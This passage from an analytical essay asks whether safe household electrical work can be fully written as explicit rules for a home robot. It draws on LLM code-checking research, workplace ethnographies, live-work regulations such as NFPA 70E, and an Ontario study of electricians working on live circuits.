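The best result so far is in *ARCHER*, from a Singapore government agency. One AI agent plans a checking program, another writes it, and a third runs it on a building model and reports the mistakes, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then tested the finished programs on building models that the agents hadn't used. With GPT-5.5, the programs agreed with human experts on 97.6% of the building elements for ten rules, at an average cost of $4.59 per rule. The 97.6% is probably a little high because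 it uses the best version from each run. Repeated testing clearly helped, as average agreement across four language models rose from 47% when one agent worked from the rule alone to 85% with the full system.

But experts had already interpreted the rules. For each one, they wrote out the logic in plain language, including its exemptions and the cases to refer to a person. The parking rule, for example, exempts bays on level 1 or above, and refers any bay 10 metres or more in length or width to a person because that size is more likely to be a modelling error. Experts also labelled 245 elements with the right answers for the agents to test against. The 97.6% therefore measures how well the agents can program a rule that people have made explicit, not how much of Singapore's code is explicit.

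*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) removes the human step, though it deals with traffic rules. A language model had to turn each rule, as written, into working Prolog. It got 60% of the rules right by direct translation, and 75% with a prompt that made it identify who does what and fill in the details of the situation before writing any logic. Traffic rules are in one way a better comparison for a household robot than rules about walls, because they govern conduct. But a robot with a quarter of its rules wrong would still be a poor choice for work near a fuse box.

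Shi and colleagues trained a small language model on Singapore's rules for drainage, sewerage and fire safety, among others. They asked it only for the skeleton of a checking program (the names and arrangement of its parts) because they expected detailed code to contain more errors that looked plausible. It produced better skeletons than larger general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, that were given one or two examples. Even so, it added an average of 18.6 parts per rule that weren't in the human version, down from 21.6 before the last stage of training. Some of these may not be mistakes, since two programmers can organise the same check differently, but a person would have to review them all.

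Language models have made it much less work to program a rule once its meaning is settled, and they are beginning to help settle the meaning. A model could easily suggest reading "recessed sufficiently" as 600 millimetres, but a hospital can rely on that figure only if a regulator accepts it.

### The house has no model

All of these systems start from building information that somebody has already prepared, and even for new buildings that information is often insufficient. Alnuzha and Bloch (2025), in *The role of machine learning in automated code checking*, reviewed 71 publications and found that people still mostly add the missing data by hand. A new standard for specifying what a model must contain may only move the manual work from checking to modelling. Alnuzha and Bloch call a comprehensive checking system "a distant goal".

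Their review concerned the design of buildings, so it also left out research on rules for site work, such as protection against falls. Dimyadi and colleagues left combining rules with operations over time to future work. The computable shares above therefore can't show how much of a work-practice standard a computer could check against a robot's record of its own movements. Some of it should be easy to check. For example, the rule that a worker tests the meter on a live source before and after using it is explicit and depends only on the order of a few events.

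A robot in a 1950s kitchen has no building model to consult, so it has to collect the facts itself. A camera can supply some of them. *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking using Door Detection* (2025) describes a program that identifies kitchens and bathrooms on a floor plan, and a robot in the room should be able to do the same. But the rules for replacing the worn socket depend on whether the box contains an earth wire, whether the cable is copper or aluminium, and whether its insulation has become brittle, none of which a floor plan or a camera in the room will show.

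The rule on earth wires would be as easy to write in Prolog as the one on basement walls. But it applies only if the box contains an earth wire, and until the robot opens the box, the correct answer is "unknown". *ARCHER* has a label for cases that need a person, and in a design office such a case can safely wait. The robot can check for an earth wire only by unscrewing the cover and pulling the socket forward. That is already electrical work, and the power has to be off before the robot starts.

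## What fieldwork finds that the written rules leave out

After switching off the power and removing an old socket, an electrician still has to make decisions that the written rules don't settle. To find out what workers rely on when making them, some researchers have spent weeks or months watching them, asking questions and sometimes doing the work themselves. This method, called *ethnography*, can reveal things that workers do but don't think to mention, which an interview or an accident report would probably miss. It is less useful for judging how common a practice is or whether it prevents accidents, because the researcher sees only a few teams and usually has no comparison group.

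None of the ethnographies discussed here followed an electrician through an occupied home. Some studied similar work on building sites and in road crews, and others studied nurses, therapists and delivery crews working in people's homes.

### What builders call common sense

British builders often say that "common sense" keeps them safe. Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden (2016), in *Introducing Site Sense*, prefer the term *site sense*, which they define as the tacit and situated knowledge that workers use on construction sites. Situated knowledge belongs to a particular kind of place and job. The researchers observed and interviewed people at seven very small English firms, including bricklayers, general builders and ground workers with 11 to 38 years' experience.

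The idea comes from coal mining, where people have talked about "pit sense" since the 1960s. A miner quoted in the paper describes recognising a bad roof by its sound, and bad air by its smell, its heaviness and the hairs moving on your legs.

The builders found their own version of common sense hard to define. One with 38 years on site answered, "Common sense is safety, isn't it?" Another thought nobody could teach it, but added that you have to keep pointing it out to people.

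Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden, in *What does ‘common sense’ really mean in health and safety?*, give more specific examples from five small firms, apparently including some of the same people. One builder checks that scaffolds have all their handrails and that excavations are fenced. Another refused to jump into a trench that had no ladder. Written rules could cover all of this, and on most sites they do.

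Experience helps people notice hazards. Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden point out that a newcomer might assume a missing handrail is part of the design. They also cite Baarts, an ethnographer who worked as an apprentice on a building site, to make the point that people without local knowledge may stand right next to a danger without noticing it. This part of site sense is largely the ability to see that a familiar rule applies.

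The miner's roof is a harder case, because a rule requiring miners to leave when the roof sounds unsafe would help only those who had learned the sound. The crack of old insulation behind a kitchen socket is similar. Instruments can sometimes replace the senses, as gas detectors did for much of what miners used to smell. Electricians can use a meter to measure how well insulation resists a current, and a rule can set a minimum reading. But a brittle cable may pass that test and then crack when someone folds it back into the box, so the reading doesn't fully replace the feel of the cable.

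Some of what workers teach each other is easy to write down. *Learning, knowledge and authority on site* (Rooke and Clark, 2005) describes the 14 weeks a researcher spent working with the crew building a seven-storey concrete frame inside a former airship hangar at Cardington, in England. One job he learned was slinging, which means tying up a load and attaching it to the crane. He watched for a while, then tried to attach a hook, and someone told him, "no, do it this way", with the open end facing outwards. A manual could include the same instruction in one line, but he got it when he needed it, from someone who had seen his mistake.

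### Watching out for each other

*Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) examines rule-breaking among road maintenance crews in Britain. The field notes describe two men, George and Norman, filling potholes on a bend in a busy road. George cuts the tarmac with a power saw and wears ear defenders, so he can't hear the traffic. Norman slows the cars, waves them through and, when a lorry has to pass, grabs George's arm to get him out of the way.

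A rule could sensibly require a lookout whenever someone works in the road with ear defenders on, but it couldn't make the lookout pay attention. The same company required its electricians to work in pairs, and one of its safety advisers suspected that the second electrician usually sat in the vehicle with a newspaper while the first went up in the lifting basket. Iszatt-White uses the word *heedfulness* for constant attention to the surroundings and to one another, and argues that crews need it as well as rules. A robot wouldn't be distracted in this way, but somebody would have to specify what it should look out for, or train it to recognise those things.

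The crew that Tutt, Pink and colleagues (2013) describe in *‘In the air’ and below the horizon* had a much more elaborate system. The workers, mostly East European, were installing glass panels on an office tower in the north of England, one of ten sites in the study. A Russian installer whom the researchers call Viktor operated a small crane on the twelfth floor. He shouted down to the ground in a mix of languages that depended on whom he was addressing, and followed hand signals from below. He used an earpiece to talk to workers on the floor beneath, whom he couldn't see. The supervisor on the ground gave loud commands only in English, and the researchers think this marked the commands as important.

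Parts of this, such as crane signals and the language of commands, could be standardised in a rule book quite easily. The rest depended on who was in the crew that month. The contractor came top of the site's safety table throughout the six months of research, so the lack of a common language clearly didn't prevent good results. But the ranking doesn't show that the mixture of languages kept anyone safe, because some of the marks were matters of opinion and the crew had other advantages, including permanent contracts and, for most of them, at least two years of working together.

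A rule's content also depends on whom its writer asks. A manager on the tower thought the shouting was mainly to keep people out from under the panel, while the workers said it was mostly about small adjustments to the panel's position. A procedure based on the manager's account would have left out the adjustments.

Knowing a workmate's habits can be dangerous too. A road foreman told Iszatt-White that people in a settled crew stop thinking about the jobs one member always does, so when that person is away, each of the others assumes somebody else has done them. The foreman liked to rotate crews for this reason. A checklist would probably work as well, and be far easier to write than instructions for doing Viktor's job.

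### Knowing whom to trust

For *Developing safety cooperation in construction* (Grytnes, Tutt and Andersen, 2020), researchers spent two days a week for four months each on two large Danish sites. They followed workers using a crane to fit concrete floors and walls three storeys up. The workers felt safe because they trusted each other's skill and knew where everyone was. Builders in the small English firms also thought trust came only from working with someone for a while. One owner let his workers use their discretion but kept walking round the site to talk to them about how they were using it.

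*Learning the Trade* (Gherardi and Nicolini, 2002), a study of an Italian building site, found that newcomers pick up this kind of knowledge as they work, by watching, asking and trying things. Rooke and Clark quote Gherardi and Nicolini's description of safety as "a mental habit applied in everyday action". Newcomers also learn "who knows what and who can be asked what in what circumstances", a phrase Tutt and colleagues quote.

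Nobody could write that list for a site that doesn't exist yet. The usual substitute is a certificate. British construction workers normally carry a card showing that they have had safety training, but several of the builders interviewed by Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden complained that newcomers had the card but lacked common sense. The American electrical code's definition of a qualified person has the same weakness, since someone can complete the training and still be careless.

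A rule can sometimes make trust unnecessary, though. Under NFPA 70E, the worker tests for voltage even if a colleague has said that the circuit is off. A robot that always did this wouldn't have to judge whether the householder had switched off the right breaker. It would still have to decide whom to believe about things it couldn't test, such as whether anyone in the house depends on a medical device plugged into the same circuit.

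### A professional and a guest

The most useful evidence from inside homes comes from *Other People's Homes as Sites of Uncertainty* (Pink, Morgan and Dainty, 2015). Morgan spent six weeks with a British health service team of community nurses and therapists, joining them on more than 30 home visits, and five weeks with a retailer's delivery crew, which made about 17 deliveries on heavier shifts. Both groups have to work safely in someone else's home, which nobody has arranged for the job, as an electrician does and a household robot would. They aren't tradespeople, though, so the study can't show how an electrician judges a cable.

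Both groups had plenty of written rules. The delivery crew's instructions covered what to wear, where to park and how to plan a route into the house. The health staff had a policy on working alone, which told them to sign out with the address and time, carry a phone and an alarm, visit new homes in pairs and agree on a code word for danger. The workers found such guidance helpful but didn't think it could cover everything. One pointed out that even if the patient was no trouble, a neighbour or relative could walk in and change the situation.

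On one visit, a nurse took off her shoes at the door before crossing a cream carpet to give a patient medication. She told Morgan afterwards that this was a way of showing respect, and that she wouldn't do it in every home. Another nurse said she took her shoes off for cream carpets, in homes where the family's culture objected to shoes, and in every home when it rained or snowed. Shoes protect nurses from sharp objects and dropped equipment, so Pink and colleagues infer that the first nurse had judged the floor safe, although she never said so.

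The second nurse's explanation is nearly a rule already, since a policy could list its three conditions. The policy would also need an exception for unsafe floors, and applying that exception would take most of the judgement. A simpler rule might work almost as well. Staff could ask the householder, or wear shoe covers in every home. A robot could clean its feet or wheels whenever it came in from the garden, whatever the colour of the carpet.

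In another home, a physiotherapist helped a patient get out of bed in a very tight space and walk a short way with a frame. To clear a path, the staff picked things up off the floor and tied back a cord that the patient used to switch on the light from bed. Before leaving, the physiotherapist put everything back. The cord could have tripped the patient during the walk, but if it had stayed tied back, the patient might have had to search for the light in the dark.

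"Put back whatever you move" is an easy rule to write, and a robot could check that it had complied by comparing pictures of the room from before and after. It is harder for the robot to recognise both that the cord is in the way and that the patient needs it. A robot told to keep the floor clear might well tie up the cord and leave it that way.

Workers in both groups said they had to be both a "professional" and a "guest". They took care to ask before moving furniture, ornaments or pictures, and seldom asked anyone to turn off the television, even when Morgan found it hard to concentrate. But a professional sometimes has to overrule a host. One nurse saw that her description of a patient's condition was distressing a relative, so she apologised, reassured the relative and asked them to leave the room while she finished the assessment.

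An employer could write down which decisions belong to the householder, such as those about the television, and which belong to the professional. An electrician would need such a list when a householder wants the power back on before the cover plate is in place. It would be much harder to specify how to refuse without losing the householder's cooperation, which the health staff considered essential to the work. Customs also vary between homes, which is one reason to have robots learn each household's preferences.

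Some of this knowledge may be unwritten for social reasons. The health staff rarely discussed whether a home felt safe, and Pink and colleagues suggest this was partly because their profession expects them not to express judgements about patients. A nurse who feels uneasy in a dim and smelly block of flats may be able to explain why, but would probably not want to write the reason in the patient's file.

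### Rules that workers break

*‘You couldn’t finish the job without breaking the rules’* (Oswald, Aboagye-Nimo and colleagues, 2015) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork on a British infrastructure project worth more than £500 million. The title comes from a conversation with a worker called Paul. A safety adviser had just told him to fasten the crotch strap on his life jacket, which stops the jacket from riding up over the wearer's head when it inflates. Paul objected that the strap could catch on things. He also took off his gloves where they might get caught, his safety glasses when they steamed up, and his helmet in a confined space where it blocked his view.

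Many of his colleagues also used their own judgement about following procedures. In a survey of 475 people on the project, 62% said they "sometimes" did so, and another 10% said "always".

Some complaints of this sort are well founded. The road company that Iszatt-White studied once required hard hats on every site, including for workers who ran across three lanes of motorway to put out signs. A hat could fall off, and the worker might go back for it. The company eventually granted exemptions. Builders in the small English firms said compulsory gloves could weaken their grip on some tools.

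But the way to fix a bad general rule is often to write a more specific one. The hard-hat exemptions were written rules too, and a glove rule could list the tools it applies to. Most of Paul's examples could be written into rules in the same way. Steamed-up glasses, for instance, are easy enough to describe. These examples are good evidence against requiring the same equipment for every task, but much weaker evidence that safe work can't be specified.

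It can also be hard to find out why someone broke a rule. On one of the Danish sites, a worker was fitting edge protection three floors up without a safety line, and a manager disciplined both him and his partner. The two men told the researchers they had asked for lines and never received them. The foreman said he had heard nothing about this and thought the men didn't feel at risk. Another worker said a line made him feel less safe, because it might hold him back if a gust caught a concrete panel and he had to jump aside. Grytnes and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that workers and managers have different ideas of safety. But if the lines never arrived, changing those ideas would not have helped, because the company still needed to buy the lines.

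### When experience misleads

Experience is a poor guide to harm that develops slowly. Years of using drills and power saws can cause vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition of the hands. When Iszatt-White asked road workers about it, they often said they had done the job for 20 years without trouble. Some worked without the special gloves their employer supplied, guessed their exposure at the end of the day, and kept working past the legal limit. One foreman who knew the limits developed the condition after using a chainsaw for too long to get a tree-clearing job back on schedule.

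A timer and a fixed limit would have protected him better than his own judgement did. Some electrical faults are like this too. A loose terminal behind a kitchen socket can overheat for years before it starts a fire, and the electrician who left it loose may never hear about it. An electrician could therefore do this job badly throughout a long career without knowing it.

Even when a mistake shows up at once, someone can get hurt learning from it. Builders told Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden about people who used "wackers", machines that pound the ground flat, without ear defenders. These people temporarily lost their hearing and didn't do it again.

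At Cardington, trial and error was the most common way to learn, even for experienced workers. The crew was used to pouring concrete with a pump, but for one floor they had to use a skip, a large container that hangs from the crane. On the first attempt, half a dozen people got in each other's way, and Rooke and Clark thought the skip might catch someone or someone might trip on the steel bars. The crew gradually learned to control the flow and to keep the vibrating tool out of the way until the skip had moved off. The time to empty a skip fell from about 80 seconds to under 30, and the work looked calmer. Someone with experience of skips could have written down most of these lessons before the first pour.

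On the infrastructure project, workers were extending the cables of a construction hoist when one put his head over the handrail of the moving hoist to see whether anything was snagging. His head jammed between the rail and a cable guide, causing a minor facial injury. A scaffolder said that, with or without training, it should have been common sense not to lean out. The site manager replied that there was no such thing as common sense in construction, and that anyone who used it as an excuse would be "laughed out of court".

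Workers also pass on bad habits. The manager of a gang on one of the Danish sites told Grytnes and colleagues that nobody was supposed to enter the area where the crane was lifting concrete, and that it should have been chained off. But the gang went in anyway and didn't put up a chain. A newcomer there would have learned that this was normal. In one of the five English firms, the owner and a colleague used "common sense" mainly as a reason to dismiss official safety rules, and the owner stressed finishing the work as fast as possible.

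*‘Not exactly by the book’*, based on ten months with carpenter apprentices in Denmark, describes a more deliberate habit. The apprentices practically ignored danger so that they could concentrate on the task. They believed that dwelling on the risks would make them insecure, which would make the work unsafe. This makes some sense for a person on a high beam, but it must also make some hazards easier to miss. A robot doesn't need to keep up its nerve, so its designers have no reason to copy this habit.

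When experienced workers and engineers disagree, ethnography may not settle who is right. The Cardington crew built a makeshift loading platform without a formal design. The planning supervisor and several engineers doubted that it was stable and wanted extra support added. The crew insisted that it was perfectly safe and was slow to add the support. Rooke and Clark decline to judge who was right, because their method is meant to describe how the workers themselves understand the job. But the crew's confidence could not establish whether the platform would hold its load, which required a calculation.

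Injury figures give little support for leaving safety to experience, though they can't isolate its effect. Rooke and Clark report 4.2 deaths per 100,000 workers in British construction in 2002, nearly five times the rate for British industry as a whole. In *Apprentice or Student?*, Grytnes, Grill and colleagues (2017) report that the fatal injury rate in Danish construction is 40% above Sweden's, and they compare the two countries' trade training as a possible reason. Danish trainees learn mainly as apprentices on site, while Swedish trainees spend more of their time in school. If training explains part of the gap, time beside experienced workers doesn't guarantee safer habits, but the two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that training is a cause.

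### Whether work in homes needs tighter rules

In *The Pitfalls of Home*, Smith (2011) argues for training and tighter safety regulation for domestic workers in the United States. According to Pink and colleagues, Smith blames the lack of regulation on the work's location in private homes, its association with women's unpaid housework, the workers' isolation, and the priority given to clients' interests. These reasons explain why legislators neglected the work, but they aren't evidence that rules would fail if someone wrote and enforced them.

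Pink and colleagues accept that guidance should cover the full range of risks on a home visit, but they doubt that the proposed remedy, more legislation, would necessarily be effective, because neither laws nor on-the-spot risk assessments can account for everything that happens in a home. They would prefer that employers study how workers cope with uncertainty and build that knowledge into company procedures.

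Their fieldwork supports the claim that rules aren't enough, but it is weak evidence against Smith. The nurses and delivery workers could improvise safely partly because they already had training, written procedures, mobile phones, colleagues and an employer with legal duties. A cleaner who works alone for a private client may have none of these, and Morgan's visits can't show how much such a worker would gain from basic protections.

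Some hazards are also easier to regulate than others. Cook (2008), a British safety writer cited by Pink and colleagues, separates the hazards of a task from those of the home where someone does it. Task hazards are easier to regulate because the procedure for isolating a circuit, for example, is much the same in every house. Home hazards include dogs, loose carpets and relatives. Even in the home, some problems are simple to remedy. A Canadian study of home-care workers, also cited by Pink and colleagues, found persistent concerns about rushing between clients and about difficult family members. An employer can fix the rushing by allowing more time between visits, but changing the schedule won't change how relatives behave.

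Enforcement may be the weakest part of Smith's proposal. Inspectors seldom see inside private homes, and Smith acknowledges that clients may reject safety measures that disrupt the look and feel of the place. A householder could be just as unwilling to accept a robot that beeps warnings or won't work near a playing child.

The road contracts provide some evidence that rules and informal knowledge work best together. Iszatt-White reports that the contracts with the lowest accident rates used rules to raise safety problems and gave workers a large part in solving them. At one meeting, a worker explained that anti-vibration gloves got stuck in the grip of a tool, and the manager agreed to test other combinations of gloves and tools straight away. The contracts may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the meetings prevented accidents. *Safety* (2024), a more recent workplace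 ethnography, also favours writing rules with the workers, but finds that this works only when managers are responsive. A cleaner alone in a client's house has no such meeting to attend, which is a large part of Smith's case for regulation.

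## Why electricians work on live circuits

"Switch the circuit off first" is probably the best candidate for a complete written rule about conduct, because it deals with the job's main danger and hardly changes from house to house. Yet many experienced electricians have done *energised work*, meaning work on or near parts that are still live. Some did so knowingly, while others had followed the rule or thought they had.

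### The rule and its exceptions

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) requires employers to have live parts switched off before an employee works on or near them, unless the employer can demonstrate that one of two exceptions applies. The first covers cases where switching off would add to the danger, for example by stopping life-support equipment or an emergency alarm. The second covers tasks that are "infeasible" with the power off because of the equipment's design or operation, such as testing that requires a live circuit. Neither exception covers working live just to save time. Parts below 50 volts can stay live if this doesn't increase the risk of burns or explosions, but that allowance doesn't cover an American kitchen socket, which carries 120 volts.

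When an exception applies, NFPA 70E generally requires a qualified person and a signed permit explaining why the work has to be live. The 2027 edition also requires a second person trained in emergency response. According to *Changes to Article 130* (Phillips, 2026), that person must stand by outside the danger zone whenever the permit requires protective equipment against shock or *arc flash*, the burst of heat and light when current jumps through air.

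British law relies more on judgement. *The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989* allow live work only if it is "unreasonable in all the circumstances" for the conductor to be dead, it is reasonable for the person to work near it while it is live, and suitable precautions are taken. *Electricity at work* (2013), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the example of a network operator connecting a new customer to a street main. Cutting off many other customers to make the connection might be unreasonable, but the operator would need very strict procedures to do the work live.

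Australia's Northern Territory gives electricians almost no discretion to work live. The territory's safety regulator, NT WorkSafe, says in its notice *Survive Don't Work Live* that electricians may not install, repair or alter anything still connected to the supply. The only exemption is for work done for an electricity supply authority.

A robot's maker could choose any of these versions. The American one still contains a term that requires judgement, "infeasible". *2027 NFPA 70E Update* (Phillips, 2026) lists it among the vague words that the style manual bars, but it was still in the exception in the 2024 draft of the new edition. The Northern Territory's ban would be the simplest choice for a robot that replaces sockets, because only the test for voltage needs the power on. The maker would have to allow that test explicitly, since HSE counts testing a live system as live work.

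### From the breaker to the meter

In its draft of the 2027 edition of NFPA 70E, NFPA (2024) sets out the steps for making a circuit safe and requires workers to take them in order as far as feasible. The main ones for a house, with the reason for each, are these:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identify every source of supply | One box can hold wires from two circuits, and a generator or solar battery can feed a house from a second direction |
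| Switch off each source | A control such as a push button may stop an appliance but leave its wiring live |
| Release stored energy | Some components hold a charge after the supply is off |
| Lock each switch off | Somebody in another room may turn it back on |
| Attach a tag | Whoever finds the lock needs to know not to remove it |
| Prove the tester on a live source | A broken tester shows no voltage on a live wire |
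| Test every conductor | The worker may have chosen the wrong breaker or missed a source |
| Prove the tester again | The tester may have failed since the first check |

Federal law requires workers to check that the tester works only on circuits above 600 volts, so for a kitchen circuit this precaution comes from NFPA 70E alone. The law is stricter about locks, which must stop anyone from operating the switch without tools or undue force. A worker can use a tag alone if no lock will fit, or if the employer can show that tags are just as safe, but must then add another safeguard, such as removing part of the circuit. *Safe isolation of low voltage installations*, guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, does not require a lock if the person relying on the switch controls it at all times, which a robot in the kitchen can't do when the breaker is in the garage.

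Both American rules also require workers to treat some switched-off circuits as live. Under federal law, this applies to any circuit that is off but has not been locked or tagged. Under the NFPA rule, it applies to every circuit until the worker has completed all the steps that apply. This is a good model for a robot's rules because it gives a definite instruction when the robot doesn't know whether the wires are live.

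NFPA requires the test to include a meter reading between the conductors and another from each conductor to earth. If the return wire has come loose upstream, the meter may show almost nothing between the two wires in the box even though one of them is still live. The reading to earth shows that it is live. But the 1950s kitchen has no earth wire in the box, so the worker has to find another earth connection, perhaps with a long lead. The worn socket is also a problem, because a plug-in tester may make poor contact in its loose slots and show no voltage when the socket is live.

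The worker has to test the circuit again if it changes or if the job has been left unattended. A robot that left to recharge would therefore have to repeat the test when it returned. Federal law also sets a sequence for restoring power. A qualified person checks that no tools are left behind, warns everyone nearby, has whoever fitted the lock remove it, and then checks that people are clear.

Phillips reports that the 2027 edition adds required tests to this procedure for cases where a voltage reading can't show that a circuit is dead. Airfield lighting, for example, can have very low voltage but a dangerous current. This makes no difference in a kitchen, but it shows that the committee was still finding cases that its most basic test missed.

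Permanently installed testers can make it easier to check for voltage, because nobody has to reach in with a probe. The Daily Reporter (2026) recommends them, but NFPA accepts them only if they test the wires at the point of work. A tester in the main panel, for example, wouldn't show that the kitchen box is dead.

Nearly all of this is explicit enough for a computer to check from a robot's record. The first step is the hard one, because NFPA tells workers to find "all possible sources" from up-to-date drawings, diagrams and labels, and few old houses have any drawings of their wiring.

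### Sixty electricians in Ontario

Ontario's Electrical Safety Authority, which licenses electrical contractors, ran a poster campaign called "Don't Work Live". The number of electrical workers killed in the province stayed fairly stable, so the authority paid for research into why electricians still worked live. *Using grounded theory and mental modeling to understand influences on electricians’ safety* (Austin, Kovacs and colleagues, 2020) reports that research.

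The researchers first reviewed earlier studies and held a day-long workshop with 19 experts, including regulators, contractors, supervisors and electricians. Together they drew a diagram of what might influence an electrician's decisions about safety. The researchers then used the diagram to plan telephone interviews, averaging 45 minutes, with 60 Ontario electricians. They picked the 60 from 1,576 people who had answered an online survey, aiming for a range of experience, firm sizes and types of work.

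The electricians knew that live work was dangerous, and 85% mentioned getting home safely when asked about their goals at work. Yet 90% of those with more than ten years' experience, and 60% of the rest, described having worked live. They usually thought the task required it. Fault-finding and testing were the most common examples, and the law allows live work for some of this. Convenience was a less common reason, with one electrician admitting that switching off would sometimes cause "more headaches".

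About 25% of the electricians felt pressured to work live, usually because a customer or manager didn't want to lose power. Only one said he couldn't refuse, but about 20% suggested that they often agreed. Others negotiated, including one crew that arranged to do a job at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when the factory could stop production. The researchers note that night work has its own risks, such as fatigue and bad lighting.

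The most important finding for a written rule is that 45% had worked on a circuit they believed was dead and found it live. One, aged 18 or 19, asked his boss, heard that the circuit was dead, and grabbed a conductor at 220 volts. He has checked for himself ever since. Another took the cover off a ceiling box that was supposed to be dead, got a 600-volt shock, and woke about 45 minutes later hanging half off the scaffold.

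Electricians sometimes worked on live circuits by mistake because someone had switched off the wrong circuit or turned the power back on, or because the equipment had a second supply. Missing diagrams also contributed, as did wiring by untrained homeowners and handymen that made no sense. The full procedure would catch many of these mistakes, but when asked about their precautions, only about half the electricians mentioned locks or tags. Slightly more mentioned testing, and only a few mentioned checking that the tester worked. About 25% reported doing no hazard assessment before a job.

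Austin and colleagues summarise the interviews in a decision tree. It starts with the hazard assessment, which should inform the decision about whether to work live. An electrician who decides to work live may be right, may mistakenly believe that the task qualifies, or may know that the decision is wrong. An electrician who decides against live work can refuse the job, negotiate, or switch off the power and do the job. But the attempt to switch off can fail, or somebody may restore the power, and the electrician then works live without knowing it.

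To work safely on a dead circuit, according to the researchers, all six of these conditions have to hold:

1. The electrician knows the situation accurately, with the help of a hazard assessment.
2. The electrician knows when live work is appropriate.
3. The electrician resists the temptation to work live for convenience.
4. The electrician can walk away or negotiate safe conditions.
5. The electrician has the skills, information and tools to switch off properly.
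6. Nobody else turns the power back on, deliberately or by accident.

These results come from what electricians told an interviewer, and nobody observed them at work. The researchers did not choose the 60 to represent all electricians, and they warn that people who volunteer for a safety study may care more about safety than most. Not everyone was asked the same questions, so the percentages are minimums for this group and not estimates for the whole trade. The interviews can't show whether most live work is deliberate or accidental, but they are good evidence that accidental live work happens, since so many of the electricians had experienced it.

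### Whether campaigns and bans reduce live work

Many of the Ontario electricians said they worked live less often than they used to, and several credited the campaign, which unions and then employers had taken up. About 80% thought electrical work had become safer over the past ten years. The steady number of deaths doesn't necessarily contradict them, because yearly deaths in one province may be too few to show a modest improvement. It is also possible that the campaign reduced deliberate live work but did little about circuits that people wrongly believed were dead. HSE attributes most electrical accidents to work on equipment that people think is dead or to live work without proper training, equipment or precautions. It doesn't separate the two, so the second explanation remains a reasonable guess.

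Ontario later began to record whether the lack of a hazard assessment had probably contributed to each workplace death from electricity. Austin and colleagues report that it probably had in 26% of deaths from 2006 to 2015, 20% from 2007 to 2016, and 19% from 2008 to 2017. The first two periods share nine of their ten years, so the drop of six percentage points between them is more likely to reflect small numbers or a change in classification than a sudden change in behaviour.

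Other research from Ontario is less encouraging about electricians' ability to refuse live work. *When choice is really no choice at all* (Capkun, 2022) describes studies by Gavan Howe, who has questioned hundreds of electricians and apprentices since 2008. In 2020 their greatest safety concern was pressure to work faster, followed closely by fear of reprisal for refusing live work. Nearly all of the electricians whom Austin and colleagues asked had said they could refuse, but some may have been overconfident, since it is easier to say this on the telephone than to refuse on site. Howe also believes that electricians often don't report injuries because they fear losing their next job, which would make falling injury figures hard to trust.

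The most recent official figures cited here come from the Northern Territory, where live work is illegal. Between 2019 and June 2024, two electrical workers died by electrocution, one of them an apprentice. Another 20 received compensation for injuries, and the regulator received 52 notifications of electric shocks, 17 of which involved apprentices. NT WorkSafe gives no figures for an earlier period and doesn't separate accidents during deliberate live work from other accidents. The regulations it cites date only from 2024. The figures therefore show that electricians still get hurt, but not whether the ban has helped.

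Austin and colleagues cite larger but older counts, including 3,378 deaths from electrical injuries at work in the United States between 1992 and 2002, and report that electricians account for 31% of such deaths. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 Swedish electricians, published in 2016, in which 54% had suffered an electrical injury. SHP, a British safety magazine, reported that more than a third of an audience of apprentices in Northern Ireland had received a shock at work, and that many thought it was inevitable.

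### The same decisions for a robot

A robot that reliably follows its rules would do a hazard assessment before every job, a step that a quarter of the Ontario electricians reported skipping. But an assessment covers only what the robot can find out beforehand. *Live Work on the Live Line* (Lima, Gemma and Heloani, 2025) describes Brazilian power-line electricians whose manual set out 123 tasks in detail. One of them went up to repair a switch and found that the wooden beam holding it, which looked sound from outside, was rotten inside. A robot asked to replace the worn socket would have the same difficulty, because it could see a clean cover plate but not the wiring behind it.

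A strict rule helps most with the decision whether to work live. Under a flat ban, the robot couldn't justify an exception or skip the breaker to save a walk to the garage, but it would have to leave some fault-finding to an electrician. The robot also has no shift to finish, though its maker could reintroduce time pressure by rewarding speed in training.

The ban on live work is still useful for robots, even if they can't be electrocuted. A screwdriver that slips on a live terminal can start a fire whoever is holding it, and a robot with metal hands could pass a shock on to a child who touches it.

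A robot can also refuse live work more easily than an electrician who depends on the next contract. The householder may still say no when the robot asks to turn off the power, perhaps because of a video call or a full freezer. If the robot then refuses the job, the householder may change the socket themselves, untrained and with the power on. The robot would do more good by explaining the danger and offering to start after the call. A maker could script much of this, but persuading a particular person to wait takes some skill. Austin and colleagues found that electricians needed this skill too, and knew of no standard training in it.

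If an oxygen machine shared the circuit, the American exception for life-support equipment would allow live work but not require it. Running the machine from another circuit for half an hour would usually be better.

Hidden wiring faults would remain. Austin and colleagues accept that an electrician can do everything right with the information available and still fail to make a circuit dead. The robot might rely on a wrong label on the panel or miss a second circuit in the box. Testing every conductor should reveal either mistake, provided the probes make good contact. If one slips off a small terminal, the meter shows no voltage, just as it would on a dead wire. Checking the meter before and after the test doesn't catch this, because it shows only that the meter works. The robot needs a way to confirm that both probes are touching metal, which is harder for a machine than remembering the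 sequence.

Other people could still restore the power. A lock on the breaker prevents most accidents of this kind, but the householder owns the panel and can remove the lock. The robot could leave a voltage sensor connected to the wires while it works. The sensor would detect at once that the power was back, but wouldn't stop anyone from restoring it.

A rule in NFPA 70E would help protect the toddler before the test. At the voltage of a kitchen socket, an unqualified person must stay at least 3 feet 6 inches from exposed live parts unless a qualified person escorts them. A robot could measure that distance with its cameras and stop work whenever a child came closer. But stopping protects the child only if the robot also covers the opening or blocks the way to it.

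A few of the Ontario electricians worried that strict rules could leave apprentices unprepared. Apprentices there learn most of their safety practice on the job, so those who never see live work may not know what to do when they meet it unexpectedly. One electrician said of today's apprentices that "they're not trained to do it as much nowadays". The study didn't test whether apprentices without this experience have more accidents. Beginners could practise responding to an unexpected live wire on a training rig, so this worry isn't a good reason to let them work live.

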